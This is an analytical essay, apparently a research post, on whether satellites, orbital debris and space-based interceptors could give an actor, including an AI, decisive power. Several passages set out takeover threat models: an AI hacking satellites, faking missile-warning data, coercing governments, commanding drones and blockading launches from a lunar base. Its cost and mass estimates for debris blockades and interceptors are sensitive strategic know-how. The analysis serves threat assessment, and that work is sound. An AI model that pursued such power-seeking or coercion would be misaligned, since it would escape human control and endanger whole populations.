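A 2023 British government estimate put the cost of losing satellite navigation for seven days at £7.64 billion, or about £1.1 billion a day. That is roughly 15% of Britain's daily output, whereas RTI's figure was less than 2% of American daily output. The two studies counted different things, and the British one included harm such as slower emergency services. If an outage cost the United States the same share of its output as in the British estimate, the bill would be more than $10 billion a day, slightly more than COVID-19 cost.

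The pandemic figure appears to be an average over four years. Researchers at the University of Southern California estimated that COVID-19 would cost the American economy $14 trillion from 2020 to the end of 2023, or $9.6 billion a day. The United States kept its government throughout, so losses on that scale would be unlikely to give an AI lasting control, even if the British estimate is closer to the truth. They might still be enough to win concessions from a government expecting an election soon.

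The analysis also says that less than 5% of the world's communications go by satellite. That figure probably comes from the common estimate that undersea cables carry more than 95% of data between countries. The estimate measures volume, so a streamed film counts for far more than a ship's distress call. After a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, satellites were almost the country's only link to the rest of the world for five weeks.

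The figures for backup clocks are more reliable, but they apply only to organisations that have bought good ones. NIST reports that its rubidium-based clocks stay within a millionth of a second of the correct time for about 73 hours without GPS. The caesium version drifts by about 1.2 billionths of a second a day, so after eight months it is off by less than 300 billionths of a second. Major stock exchanges have clocks like these. Phone networks are less well prepared, and NIST warned that the effect of a long, widespread GPS outage on them "would likely be staggering".

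The thought experiment gives the AI more power than its assumptions allow. It assumes the AI cannot enter military systems, but the US Space Force operates the GPS satellites, so the AI could not turn GPS off directly. It would have to drown out or imitate the signals, and most commercial satellites don't transmit on the right frequencies. The AI may therefore be unable to cause the complete outage on which the $1 billion estimate is based.

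### Adding military satellites and forces on the ground

Two of the assumptions make the AI weaker than a real one might be. An AI that could break into hundreds of commercial satellites might also find a way into some military ones, or commanders might give it access. And an AI that wanted power would have no reason to limit itself to space. The analysis therefore shows only that satellites are not enough to take over the world. They could still help an AI that was trying to do so.

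Some military satellites watch for nuclear missiles, and an AI that could feed false data into such a system would have leverage that has little to do with the daily cost of an outage. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An AI would know to make a fake attack look larger. It would still have to fool ground radars and other sources, but a government might have only minutes to compare them.

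The operator of a navigation system can also favour its own side. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres, while its own forces received a more accurate one. An AI that controlled both the satellites and an army of drones could similarly give its own drones accurate positions while forcing its opponents' machines to navigate by other methods.

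Satellite communications would let the AI command machines anywhere without relying on cables that its opponents might cut. They have proved useful to Ukraine's army, but its dependence on a single network, Starlink, is risky. When a software failure shut Starlink down for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian units lost connections along the front. Just before an attack, an AI that ran such a network could disconnect opponents who relied on it while keeping its own forces connected.

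Satellite images are also much more valuable to someone with weapons that can strike what they show. Bajraktari credits commercial satellites with helping Ukraine track Russian forces and direct attacks with a precision once available only to governments with their own spy satellites. Suppose a missile launcher drives away at 50 km/h just after a satellite photographs it. If the next picture comes 6.3 hours later, the launcher could be anywhere in an area about the size of Poland. With ten times as many satellites, the gap shrinks to 38 minutes and the search area is 100 times smaller.

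Mobile launchers help countries retaliate after a nuclear attack, so locating them by satellite would matter for deterrence. According to the August analysis, satellites alone probably could not locate enough of a country's nuclear forces to disarm it, because submarines are hidden underwater, but satellites combined with underwater sensors, patrol aircraft and uncrewed submarines might seriously weaken its ability to strike back. A government that feared losing that ability might concede a great deal, perhaps including its right to launch rockets.

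An AI with forces on the ground would also avoid the weaknesses that defeat an AI with only satellites. It could guard its ground stations, build and launch replacement satellites, and stop its opponents from repairing their own systems. Starting with a rocket company would make this much easier, because the company would already have the factories, launch sites and trained staff. An AI that started by hacking satellites would have to acquire all of these while governments were trying to disconnect it.

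## Could space debris close the way out?

Debris could make low orbit useless to satellites, but it probably couldn't keep rockets from leaving Earth. A rocket crosses the crowded orbits in minutes, so it can survive debris that would destroy a satellite within days. Anyone trying to block rockets would have to put thousands of tonnes of debris into orbit while other countries watched, and shielding could undo much of the effort.

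### How one collision could lead to many

In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler described a chain reaction in which collisions in orbit make debris that causes more collisions. People now call this Kessler syndrome.

Lewis and Kessler (2025), in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, examined the fragments of six satellites broken up by collisions or weapons tests. At 10 km/s, a fragment can shatter a satellite 1,250 times its mass. The typical satellite left 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another like it. Most such fragments hit nothing before drag from the upper atmosphere brings them down. A chain reaction begins where satellites are so numerous, and the air so thin, that collisions make fragments faster than drag removes them.

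By their estimate, the number of satellites and spent rocket stages in March 2025 had already passed that point at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) calls this result too pessimistic because it ignored satellites' ability to avoid collisions. Lewis accounted for this ability and tested 16 planned or existing networks separately, as though each were alone in orbit. Six might still be large enough to cause runaway growth in debris, including SpaceX's million-satellite Starmind, Blue Origin's Project Sunrise and China's Guowang.

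Runaway debris growth can be slow. Lewis's threshold only shows that fragments would multiply without limit given infinite time. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) write in *An Orbital House of Cards* that the first phase of a cascade takes decades to centuries.

Fin Moorhouse's research note for Forethought uses a simple equation to show what the outcome depends on:

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

Here N is the number of objects in orbit, L is the number people launch each year, λ is the fraction that leaves orbit each year, and β measures how readily collisions add new objects. The last term contains N² because doubling the number of objects about quadruples the number of pairs that can collide. If λ is 5% and β is one in a million, the population can level off only if L stays below λ²/(4β), or 625 objects a year. If people launch 3,000 a year, 20,000 objects become more than 200,000 within 35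 years. But if operators and drag remove 12% a year, the population levels off at about 35,000 at the same launch rate.

The equation exaggerates the later stages of a cascade because it treats a bolt as a target the size of a satellite. Moorhouse's "wild guess" is a 25% chance that, this century, a cascade overtakes the world's efforts to stop it.

Collisions could begin much sooner if satellites stopped manoeuvring to avoid them. Thiele and colleagues calculated that if all manoeuvres had ceased in June 2025, two objects would have come close enough to risk a catastrophic collision in about 5.5 days. The figure for 2018 was 164 days. An AI that steered a large satellite network might therefore cause a collision fairly quickly by doing nothing, although a cascade would involve many more collisions.

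### Why the smallest dangerous fragments matter most

ESA (2026), the European Space Agency, gives these estimates of the number of objects in orbit in August 2024:

| Size | Number | What operators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 54,000, including about 9,300 working satellites | Track them and dodge |
| 1 cm to 10 cm | 1.2 million | Very little, as most are too small to track and too big for shields |
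| 1 mm to 1 cm | 130 million | Fit shields, which stop many of them |

An aluminium ball 1 cm across weighs 1.4 grams. At 10 km/s it carries 70 kilojoules of energy, as much as a one-tonne car moving at 43 km/h, and delivers that energy to a spot the size of a fingernail.

Experts call debris "lethal non-trackable" if operators can't track it and satellites can't survive hitting it, but they disagree about what sizes the term covers. *What Floats Around Comes Around*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, applies it to fragments of 1 to 10 cm. Forethought applies it to those between 1 mm and 1 cm and attributes more than 95% of mission-ending collisions to them. Hitting a larger fragment is worse, but the smaller ones are more than 100 times as numerous. Most satellites have little shielding, so they are much more likely to be lost to a smaller fragment.

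### Would a rocket get through?

Forethought estimates a rocket's risk with a short formula:

E = nσvT

The expected number of hits on the rocket is E = nσvT, where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is its speed relative to them, and T is the time it spends among them. The rocket sweeps through a volume of σvT, and multiplying that by n gives the number of hits to expect.

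The rocket's chance of getting through without a hit is e^(−E). If we divide the crossing into a thousand short steps, each with an E/1000 chance of a hit, the rocket has to survive every step. Its chance of doing so is (1 − E/1000)^1000, which is almost exactly e^(−E).

Moorhouse estimates today's danger from the record of satellites, which debris appears to destroy at a rate of one in every 1,000 to 10,000 per year. If each presents a square metre to the debris, that is about 10⁻¹¹ lethal hits per square metre per second. For a rocket with an area of 100 square metres that takes 500 seconds to cross the debris,

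E = 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is one lost rocket in every two million launches. The estimate is rough, but the risk is low even under harsher assumptions. If all 130 million fragments in ESA's smallest size category were in the 1,000 km band that a departing rocket crosses, and any of them would destroy it, debris would destroy about one rocket in 10,000. Far more rockets than that already fail for other reasons.

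To model the aftermath of a cascade, Moorhouse assumes that 45,000 tonnes of satellites break up and that collisions break all the pieces down to the most dangerous sizes. With a further allowance for heavier traffic, the danger is 500,000 times today's. E is then 0.25, so e^(−0.25), or 78%, of launches still succeed. Operators would need about 28% more launches to get the same number of craft through.

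Starmind could weigh far more than 45,000 tonnes. According to Lewis, SpaceX gives the mass of each satellite as 3,000 kg, so a million of them would weigh three million tonnes. In a typical breakup, about 0.24% of the mass ends up in fragments between 1 mm and 1 cm. If the whole network broke up that way, there would be about 2,000 times as many of these fragments as now, and about a fifth of unshielded rockets would be lost.

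The danger would be much greater if later collisions ground nearly all of that mass down to the same sizes. Forethought thinks a million tonnes in the worst sizes and altitudes would be enough to stop unshielded rockets. At 500 km, however, the smallest fragments (1 to 5 mm) fall out of orbit in days to months, so they would be disappearing while the larger pieces were still breaking up. Starmind's orbits extend up to 2,000 km, where fragments would last far longer. An accidental cascade that blocks unshielded rockets is therefore hard to rule out if SpaceX completes the network, but almost everything would have to go wrong.

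### How much debris would a deliberate blockade need?

Somebody who wanted to block launches would not have to wait for a chain reaction, because they could send up debris that was already in small pieces. Moorhouse calculates the mass this would take on two very pessimistic assumptions, that all the debris is of the most damaging size and that every hit destroys the rocket. The result is

E = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × M

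where M is the mass of debris in kilograms. Forethought gives about 6,000 tons for E = 10 and 60,000 tons for E = 100.

Those tonnages don't follow from the formula. For E = 100 it gives about 5.9 × 10⁸ kg, or 590,000 tonnes, and for E = 10 it gives 59,000 tonnes. Moorhouse lost a factor of ten when converting kilograms to tons, and the published note still had the error in June 2026.

A second mistake makes a blockade look harder than it is. The formula assumes that the rocket sweeps through 1,000 km of debris, the thickness of the band. But the debris is also moving, so at the note's relative speed of 10 km/s, the rocket travels 5,000 km relative to the debris in 500 seconds. Correcting this divides the required mass by five. The table shows the effect of each correction, using Moorhouse's assumptions of $1,000 per kilogram and 150 tonnes per Starship.

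| | Mass for E = 10 | Mass for E = 100 | Launch cost | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes | $6 billion to $60 billion | 40 to 400 |
| Conversion to tons corrected | 59,000 tonnes | 590,000 tonnes | $59 billion to $590 billion | about 390 to 3,900 |
| Path length also corrected | 12,000 tonnes | 120,000 tonnes | $12 billion to $120 billion | 80 to 800 |

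With both corrections, a blockade takes about twice the mass that Forethought published. The smaller figure, 12,000 tonnes, is more than four times what the world launched in 2025. Launching that much would cost almost $50 billion at that year's average price of nearly $4,000 per kilogram.

Moorhouse expects the price to fall by about 98% over 15 years and concludes that a blockade could cost less than $1 billion before 2040. After the corrections, that conclusion holds for E = 10, at about $240 million, but not for E = 100, at about $2.4 billion. It also depends on a steep price drop that hasn't happened yet. The assumption that every hit is fatal matters more than either mistake. Moorhouse thinks a real blockade might need 10 to 1,000 times as much debris, even against rockets with no added protection.

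If other countries kept launching unprotected rockets, a blocker would not need to reach E = 100, because no country could overcome dense debris just by sending more rockets. To have an even chance of getting one rocket through, they would need about 0.69 × e^E launches, which is 2 when E is 1 but 15,000 when E is 10. In *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space*, an online discussion of the research, Moorhouse points out that going from 7 to 15 expected hits raises the launches needed from about 1,000 to more than two million.

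### What would defeat a blockade

Shielding works much better than extra launches because it reduces E. If E is 100, an unprotected rocket has practically no chance. If shields stop 99 of every 100 fragments that would have destroyed it, E falls to 1 and the chance of success rises to 37%.

The International Space Station already uses a suitable design, the Whipple shield. A thin outer sheet shatters the fragment, and the pieces spread out as they cross a gap, so they hit the rear wall over a much larger area. For a 2-gram fragment moving at 10 km/s and a 20 cm gap, the formula Forethought uses requires an aluminium rear wall about 8 mm thick (Forethought published 6.6 mm because its calculation omits the fragment's mass). Without the outer sheet, the wall would have to be 46 mm thick.

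For SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose two stages weigh about 30 tonnes empty, the thick wall would add around 75 tonnes and make the rocket useless. The 8 mm wall would weigh about 13 tonnes, and the fuel tanks' own walls, typically about 5 mm thick, could provide much of it. A fragment a tenth as wide needs a wall only about a thirtieth as thick, so a blocker who used smaller fragments to get more of them from the same tonnage would also make them easier to stop.

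Nobody has flown an armoured rocket through a debris cloud like this, and engines would be harder to cover than tanks. Moorhouse still thinks escaping rockets would more likely than not get through. That seems right, especially since larger rockets have less surface to protect for each tonne they carry.

Atmospheric drag would also clear small debris from the lower orbits, so the blocker would have to replace it, perhaps every few months, and would need working launch sites throughout. Higher up, the debris would last for years or centuries, but a rocket could still pass through with good enough shielding.

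A blocker would also find it hard to work in secret. Starship's first two orbital flights were 46 days apart, and at that pace 80 flights would take about ten years. At 400 flights a year they would still take about ten weeks, and in that time someone would probably inspect the cargo or notice that every flight was releasing only debris. Other governments could bomb the launch sites long before the blockade was complete.

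Anyone who succeeded in blocking access to space with debris would lose satellites of their own. Rotunda (2023), in *Space Mines*, compares orbital debris to a minefield. Those who lay mines on land or at sea know where they are and can steer around them, but debris endangers every satellite at its altitude, whoever owns it. A state or company that depended on satellites would therefore do itself serious harm by creating a blockade. An AI that had already moved its industry beyond Earth might not be deterred, and it might be able to send the debris from a base on the Moon.

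### Debris from the Moon

Debris launched from the Moon would be difficult to keep in low Earth orbit once it arrived, though launching it would take much less energy than launching from Earth. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Moon's gravity takes about 2.8 megajoules, compared with about 32 to put it into low orbit from the ground on Earth.

An object falling from the Moon's distance passes close to Earth at about 11 km/s, roughly 3 km/s too fast for a low orbit, so it swings past and climbs back out. It could lose the extra speed by dipping repeatedly into the upper atmosphere, but Forethought estimates that this would take three to six months and require careful steering. Loose rock can't steer, so nearly all of it would burn up or remain in stretched orbits. The base would have to pack the debris into spacecraft with engines, and the number of spacecraft would then limit the blockade,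 as it does on Earth.

*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) simulates an asteroid about 60 metres wide hitting the Moon. In the simulations, between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of rock escape the Moon's gravity, about as much as the corrected estimates for a blockade, but only about 1% to 6% of it enters Earth's atmosphere over the next hundred years. The debris could still damage satellites as it passes, and *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) treats even grains a tenth of a millimetre across as a short-term hazard.

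### Ruining orbits for satellites is much easier

In Moorhouse's pessimistic scenario for a debris cascade, 78% of rockets would still get through, but a satellite would face lethal hits at a rate of about 100 a year, so it would last less than four days on average.

Governments have already made this kind of debris, usually by shooting at their own satellites. The target's altitude largely determines how long the debris stays in orbit. In 2007 China destroyed a weather satellite about 860 km up and created more than 3,500 trackable fragments, many of which will stay in orbit for decades or centuries. An American test in 1985, at 525 km, left 285, all of which fell back within about 15 years. Russia's test in 2021, at about 485 km, made more than 1,500.

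Weapons like these could not stop people from leaving Earth, because they can only break up what is already in orbit, which is about 15,000 tonnes of human-made objects. If someone shattered all of it in the usual way, there would be about ten times as many fragments between 1 mm and 1 cm as now. Even if every hit destroyed a rocket, roughly one rocket in a thousand would be lost, although most satellites would be gone.

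No state has yet destroyed another's satellite with an anti-satellite weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that even testing these weapons gains a country little, since the debris threatens that country's own satellites and those of its allies, and everyone knows who is responsible. This reasoning should deter countries that rely on satellites, but it is weaker for a country that has few and faces an enemy with thousands.

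A nuclear explosion can ruin orbits while creating hardly any debris. On 9 July 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the blast in a radiation belt that lasted for years and disabled at least six satellites. One was Telstar 1, an early communications satellite launched the day after the explosion.

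People could still leave Earth, because radiation, like debris, does the most harm to whatever stays in it longest. The Soviet Union sent two cosmonauts into orbit in August 1962, and on 27 August NASA launched Mariner 2 to Venus, where it became the first spacecraft to return data from another planet.

CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz* reports accusations that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and perhaps a second weapon that would release thousands of pellets in low orbit. It compares this danger to Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz without control of the sea or air. Nearly 80% of working satellites orbit below 800 km, within range of many ballistic missiles. A modest attack, or a credible threat of one, might make insuring and replacing satellites so expensive that companies would abandon low orbit. An AI or a small group could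 use the same threat to extract concessions if it had less to lose than its victims.

An AI that ran a very large satellite network could deny orbits to others without making debris. Rotunda calculates that about 3,000 objects would make a band 2 km thick unusable to outsiders, because a satellite that moved to avoid one of them would soon be in the path of another. The network's owner could coordinate its own satellites to avoid one another, and could shift the whole network up or down to crowd out a competitor. Such a network could close altitudes selectively, which debris cannot do, but rockets could still fly through it on their way out.

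## Could rockets be stopped by force?

Debris is a slow and clumsy way to stop rockets, but a blocker could instead attack them directly, on the pad or during ascent. Pads are easy to hit, but most belong to countries with nuclear weapons or to their allies. Weapons in orbit could stop rockets without striking anyone's territory. Nobody has deployed such weapons yet, but blocking launches to orbit would probably take far fewer of them than the usual estimates for missile defence.

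### Attacking the pad

Only about two dozen sites in the world launch rockets to orbit, and spy satellites have photographed all of them. A large rocket needs a tower, fuel tanks and usually a hangar nearby, and a few ordinary cruise missiles could disable these. Repairs take months even in peacetime, as they did after the New Glenn explosion, and in a war the enemy could hit the rebuilt tower too.

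Small rockets are harder to stop this way because they don't need a fixed pad. In August 1943, American bombers wrecked a concrete bunker that Germany was building in northern France to launch V-2 missiles. Germany then switched to mobile launchers and fired about 3,000 V-2s. In 1991, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but an official survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

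China has put small satellites into orbit with rockets launched from trucks, and Russia once sold flights on Start-1, a converted mobile missile. Rockets like these carry a few hundred kilograms. A country with only these rockets could replace some of its satellites, but it couldn't build an industry in space.

The best protection for the large launch sites is the risk that attacking them would start a nuclear war. Vandenberg in California, one of SpaceX's main launch sites, also houses interceptors that defend the United States against missiles. Russia tests long-range missiles at Plesetsk, where it also launches satellites. A government that saw explosions at such a site might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

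Sabotage would be less provocative. Werner (2026) reports in *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'* that US agencies are working with industry on tools to disrupt missiles before they take off. Some of those tools would presumably also work on satellite launchers, which sit in the open for longer than missiles do.

### Why a missile shield needs thousands of interceptors

A space-based interceptor is a small missile that waits in orbit, attached to a satellite that supplies its power and communications. When a rocket takes off, the interceptor leaves the satellite and steers into the rocket's path. It is designed to reach the rocket during the boost phase, when the engines are burning and the rocket is easiest to see. For long-range nuclear missiles this phase lasts three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study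 by physicists and engineers.

A satellite in low orbit has to keep circling the Earth, so an interceptor based on one can't stay above the launch site. Suppose a missile burns for 240 seconds and the defender needs 65 seconds to detect it and work out where it is going. An interceptor that flies at 4 km/s then has 175 seconds to reach the missile and can travel 700 km in that time. A circle of that radius covers 1.5 million square kilometres, or about 0.3% of the Earth's surface. The satellite crosses the circle in a little over three minutes, and its interceptor then can't reach missiles from that site for at least the rest of the satellite's 90-minute orbit.

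To keep one interceptor in reach on average, the defender needs enough of these circles to equal the area of the Earth:

N = 4πR² / π(vt)² = (2R / vt)²

Here R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), v is the interceptor's speed and t is the time it has to fly. When vt is 700 km, N is about 330. An interceptor can destroy only one missile, so stopping ten missiles launched together requires about 3,300 interceptors.

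An average of one interceptor in range isn't good enough against nuclear weapons, because if the satellites' positions were random, none would be in range 37% of the time. The American Physical Society therefore requires at least one interceptor in range of every missile at every moment. It modelled two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170.

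| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if firing is almost automatic | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuelled | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The time available has a large effect because the formula squares it. Against the faster missile, allowing half a minute for a person to decide more than doubles the number of interceptors needed.

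The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a national missile shield would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60% of the total. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the shield would have 7,800 interceptors at $22 million each, and could engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. Air drag would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 over 20 years. At CBO's assumed launch price of $500 per kilogram, about an eighth of the 2025 average, launches make up less than 5% of the cost, so lower launch prices alone would not make the shield cheap.

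A more generous estimate leads to a similar conclusion. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) assume that an interceptor costs only $1.3 million to build, though they consider that unlikely. They still find that defending against four fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than 5,600 interceptors, which would cost $24 billion to deploy and nearly $5 billion a year to maintain.

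The attacker can also add missiles much more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. By the American Physical Society's figures, adding an eleventh missile to the salvo would cost North Korea about $20 million, and defending against it would cost the United States $10 billion to $18 billion.

### Rockets bound for orbit are easier targets

A rocket takes longer to reach orbit than a missile takes to finish its burn. Falcon 9 needs nearly nine minutes, and its engines run for almost all of that time. If the blocker again spends 65 seconds on detection and aiming, the interceptor has about 455 seconds and can cover 1,820 km. The formula then gives about 50 satellites instead of 330.

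Ten rockets launched together would require about 500 interceptors. Under the American Physical Society's stricter standard, a single liquid-fuelled missile requires about two and a half times as many as the formula gives, so 1,200 is a safer estimate for ten rockets. That is less than a sixth of CBO's 7,800. The blocker would not need CBO's second shot at each target, because it could attack any payload that reached orbit. The American Physical Society warns that these interceptors would be potent anti-satellite weapons, perhaps able to reach even geostationary orbit.

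At CBO's price, 1,200 interceptors would cost $26 billion. Lair and colleagues estimate that such an interceptor and its satellite together weigh 715 kg, so the whole force would weigh about 860 tonnes and fit on nine Starships carrying 100 tonnes each. This rough calculation ignores misses and the time an interceptor takes to pick up speed, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even so, a launch blockade looks much cheaper than a missile shield.

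Armour would not protect a rocket from an interceptor. A 50 kg interceptor that hits at 10 km/s delivers 2.5 gigajoules, the same energy as 600 kg of TNT. That is more than 30,000 times the energy of a one-centimetre fragment of the kind that shields might have to stop in a debris blockade.

People trying to leave would do better to launch many rockets at once from the same region. Each extra rocket would cost them at least $74 million, the current list price of a Falcon 9 launch, while the blocker would need another 50 to 120 interceptors, costing $1 billion to $3 billion. But large rockets need launch pads, and no country has ever launched ten large rockets to orbit within a few minutes. A blocker could therefore combine interceptors with attacks on launch pads, since each pad it destroyed would reduce the number of rockets that could launch at once.

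People could also try fast-burning solid rockets. Start-1's three main stages burn for only 186 seconds, so interceptors would have much less time to reach it. The payload would still be vulnerable to attack in orbit, although a craft headed for the Moon or beyond might leave low orbit within an hour or two.

How many rockets a blockade could let through depends on its purpose. A nuclear shield fails if one warhead reaches a city. A blockade meant to ruin a rival's satellite business would succeed if it destroyed half the rockets, since hardly anyone would insure the rest. But a blockade meant to stop self-copying craft would have to be as close to perfect as a nuclear shield.

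Launching many rockets at once would help less against lasers, because a laser can fire repeatedly. According to the American Physical Society, a well-focused 3-megawatt laser could disable a liquid-fuelled missile up to about 600 km away in 5 to 20 seconds. By the same formula, if about 450 such lasers were in orbit, one would be within range on average, and each might disable several rockets during a nine-minute climb.

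Building, focusing and cooling such a powerful laser would be harder than supplying its energy. If the laser turned 30% of its electricity into light, a 20-second shot would use about 56 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. The US Navy's 60-kilowatt HELIOS laser is a fiftieth as powerful and can destroy only soft targets, such as rubber dinghies, at short range. The physicists on the panel say there is widespread agreement that lasers able to stop long-range missiles will not be feasible within 15 years. That forecast assumes engineering progresses at roughly its usual pace, which advanced AI might change.

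### How far Golden Dome has got

In January 2025, President Trump ordered an American missile shield, soon named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. The constellation of interceptors does not exist yet. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the Space Force has awarded 12 companies 20 contracts, worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop the interceptors, and expects to start adding them to the system in 2028. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman among the companies.

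DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that Golden Dome's first large-scale tests dealt with software and the links between sensors and weapons. The programme's first phase has limited aims, which Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes as deterring both a strike meant to kill American leaders and a small attack by a rogue nation.

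Cost may rule out boost-phase interceptors before physical limits do. The administration puts the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion, less than a sixth of CBO's estimate for a shield that would carry out the president's order. Without boost-phase interceptors, CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress that if these interceptors prove unaffordable, "we will not go into production" (Defense One, 2026). In August he warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026).

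Two people who developed weapons technology for Trump's first administration, including former under secretary Michael Griffin, doubt that the interceptors can work at any price, according to Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say*. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, acknowledged the technical challenges but was "pretty convinced" that American industry could solve them. The published calculations suggest that a shield against a large arsenal would be extremely expensive, but they do not show that it is impossible.

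Other planners already want the interceptors to do more than stop missiles. A workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recommends "multi-role defenders" that would protect American satellites as well as American territory. It also advises against separate systems for offence and defence in space.

Even if Congress cancelled the full shield, the country could still have enough interceptors for a blockade. A few hundred interceptors would be almost useless against a large missile attack, but they might stop several orbital rockets at a time. Much of the system would also depend on SpaceX, which Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) says is building nearly every layer of the shield.

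### Could the United States pull up the ladder?

In the November 2026 Forethought podcast, Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could use a 99% share of launch capacity to keep rivals out of space.

Jamming would probably achieve the least of the countermeasures discussed. Interceptors can carry their own sensors, as the American Brilliant Pebbles design of the 1980s was meant to, and could be programmed in advance to hit anything that took off from a particular country. If jamming delayed them by 30 seconds, the number needed for each orbital rocket would rise only from about 50 to 56.

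Hacking could do much more damage, because a flaw in one mass-produced satellite is probably in all of them. Lair and colleagues quote Guetlein as calling command and control "our secret sauce", and its importance also makes it an obvious target. A successful intruder might disable the blockade long enough for some rockets to launch, or take control of it.

Ground-based lasers could blind or damage an interceptor's sensors. Russia said in 2019 that it had deployed its Peresvet laser with at least five divisions of mobile missiles, and China also has laser sites. However, clouds would stop the beams, and beams aimed at interceptors near the horizon would weaken as they passed through a great deal of air.

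Strikes on American launch sites would take years to defeat a finished constellation. About a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so even if nobody could replace them, nearly two-thirds would remain after two years. Strikes would work much better before the constellation was complete. The American Physical Society expects that rivals might also attack the first interceptors as they reached orbit. At the pace of Starship's first two orbital flights, nine flights would take about 14 months, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. At one flight a day, rivals would have little more than a week, although the interceptors would then need more time to spread out into their orbits.

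Anti-satellite missiles seem more promising than any of these. The missile has to reach the interceptor's height but not its speed, so launching it takes about an eighth as much energy per kilogram as putting the interceptor in orbit. Lair and colleagues cite a 1990 Livermore study which estimated that small missiles would have a 40 to 1 cost advantage over undefended Brilliant Pebbles, though they think today's Chinese and Russian weapons are much more expensive than the ones in that study.

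The interceptors could shoot back at the missiles as they climbed, so Soviet scientists favoured missiles that burned very fast. Gaps in the blockade would also close within minutes as other satellites arrived, though a nuclear explosion would leave a longer-lasting gap. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns* warns that radiation from such an explosion could disable large constellations, as it did Telstar 1 in 1962.

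A determined China or Russia could therefore probably break an American blockade, but only by starting a war in space, which it might hesitate to do over a few lost satellites. The United States would also risk war, since shooting down another country's rocket is an attack on that country, especially if the rocket has a crew.

### The danger to nuclear deterrence

A launch blockade would be ready long before a shield that could protect the United States from nuclear retaliation. Lair and colleagues calculate that stopping a salvo from China's densest missile field, which has 110 silos, would take about 27,000 interceptors, assuming 30 seconds to decide and only one interceptor for each missile. That is more than 20 times the number estimated for stopping ten orbital rockets. Such a shield would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or torpedoes, and silo missiles would be harder to stop if they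 burned faster or released decoys. A country locked out of space would therefore keep its nuclear weapons for some time.

Nuclear weapons might not help a country resist an American blockade of its launches. A threat to destroy American cities over a ruined satellite launch is hard to believe. The United States could also tighten the blockade gradually, beginning with military payloads, so that no single step seemed worth a nuclear war.

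But a rival could not be sure that the constellation would stop growing. At one Starship flight a day, the United States could launch 27,000 interceptors in about six and a half months. A government that expected to lose its deterrent by then might attack while it still could. It might also build weapons that interceptors can't easily stop. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) reports that China has invested in an orbital bombardment system to get past any future defences in space.

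Parrack forecasts that the United States would build the capability to break nuclear deterrence but not use it. That is reasonable for a government that answers to voters, since a single warhead on a large city could kill a million people by the American Physical Society's estimate. The forecast is less reassuring over decades, because an election, a coup or a security failure could put the interceptors under the command of someone willing to accept risks that their builders would not.

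Parrack and Davidson also discuss how these possibilities could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even without a space race. Both countries would have good reason to negotiate before the interceptors were in orbit, because afterwards neither could be sure what the other intended.

### What changes if an AI runs the interceptors

Faster decisions would help a missile shield much more than a launch blockade. Removing the 30 seconds of decision time would reduce the number of interceptors needed by 20,000 against ten solid-fuelled missiles, but by only about six against an orbital rocket. A blockade could therefore keep people in charge of every shot with few extra interceptors, and its operator would usually see the rocket on its pad days before launch.

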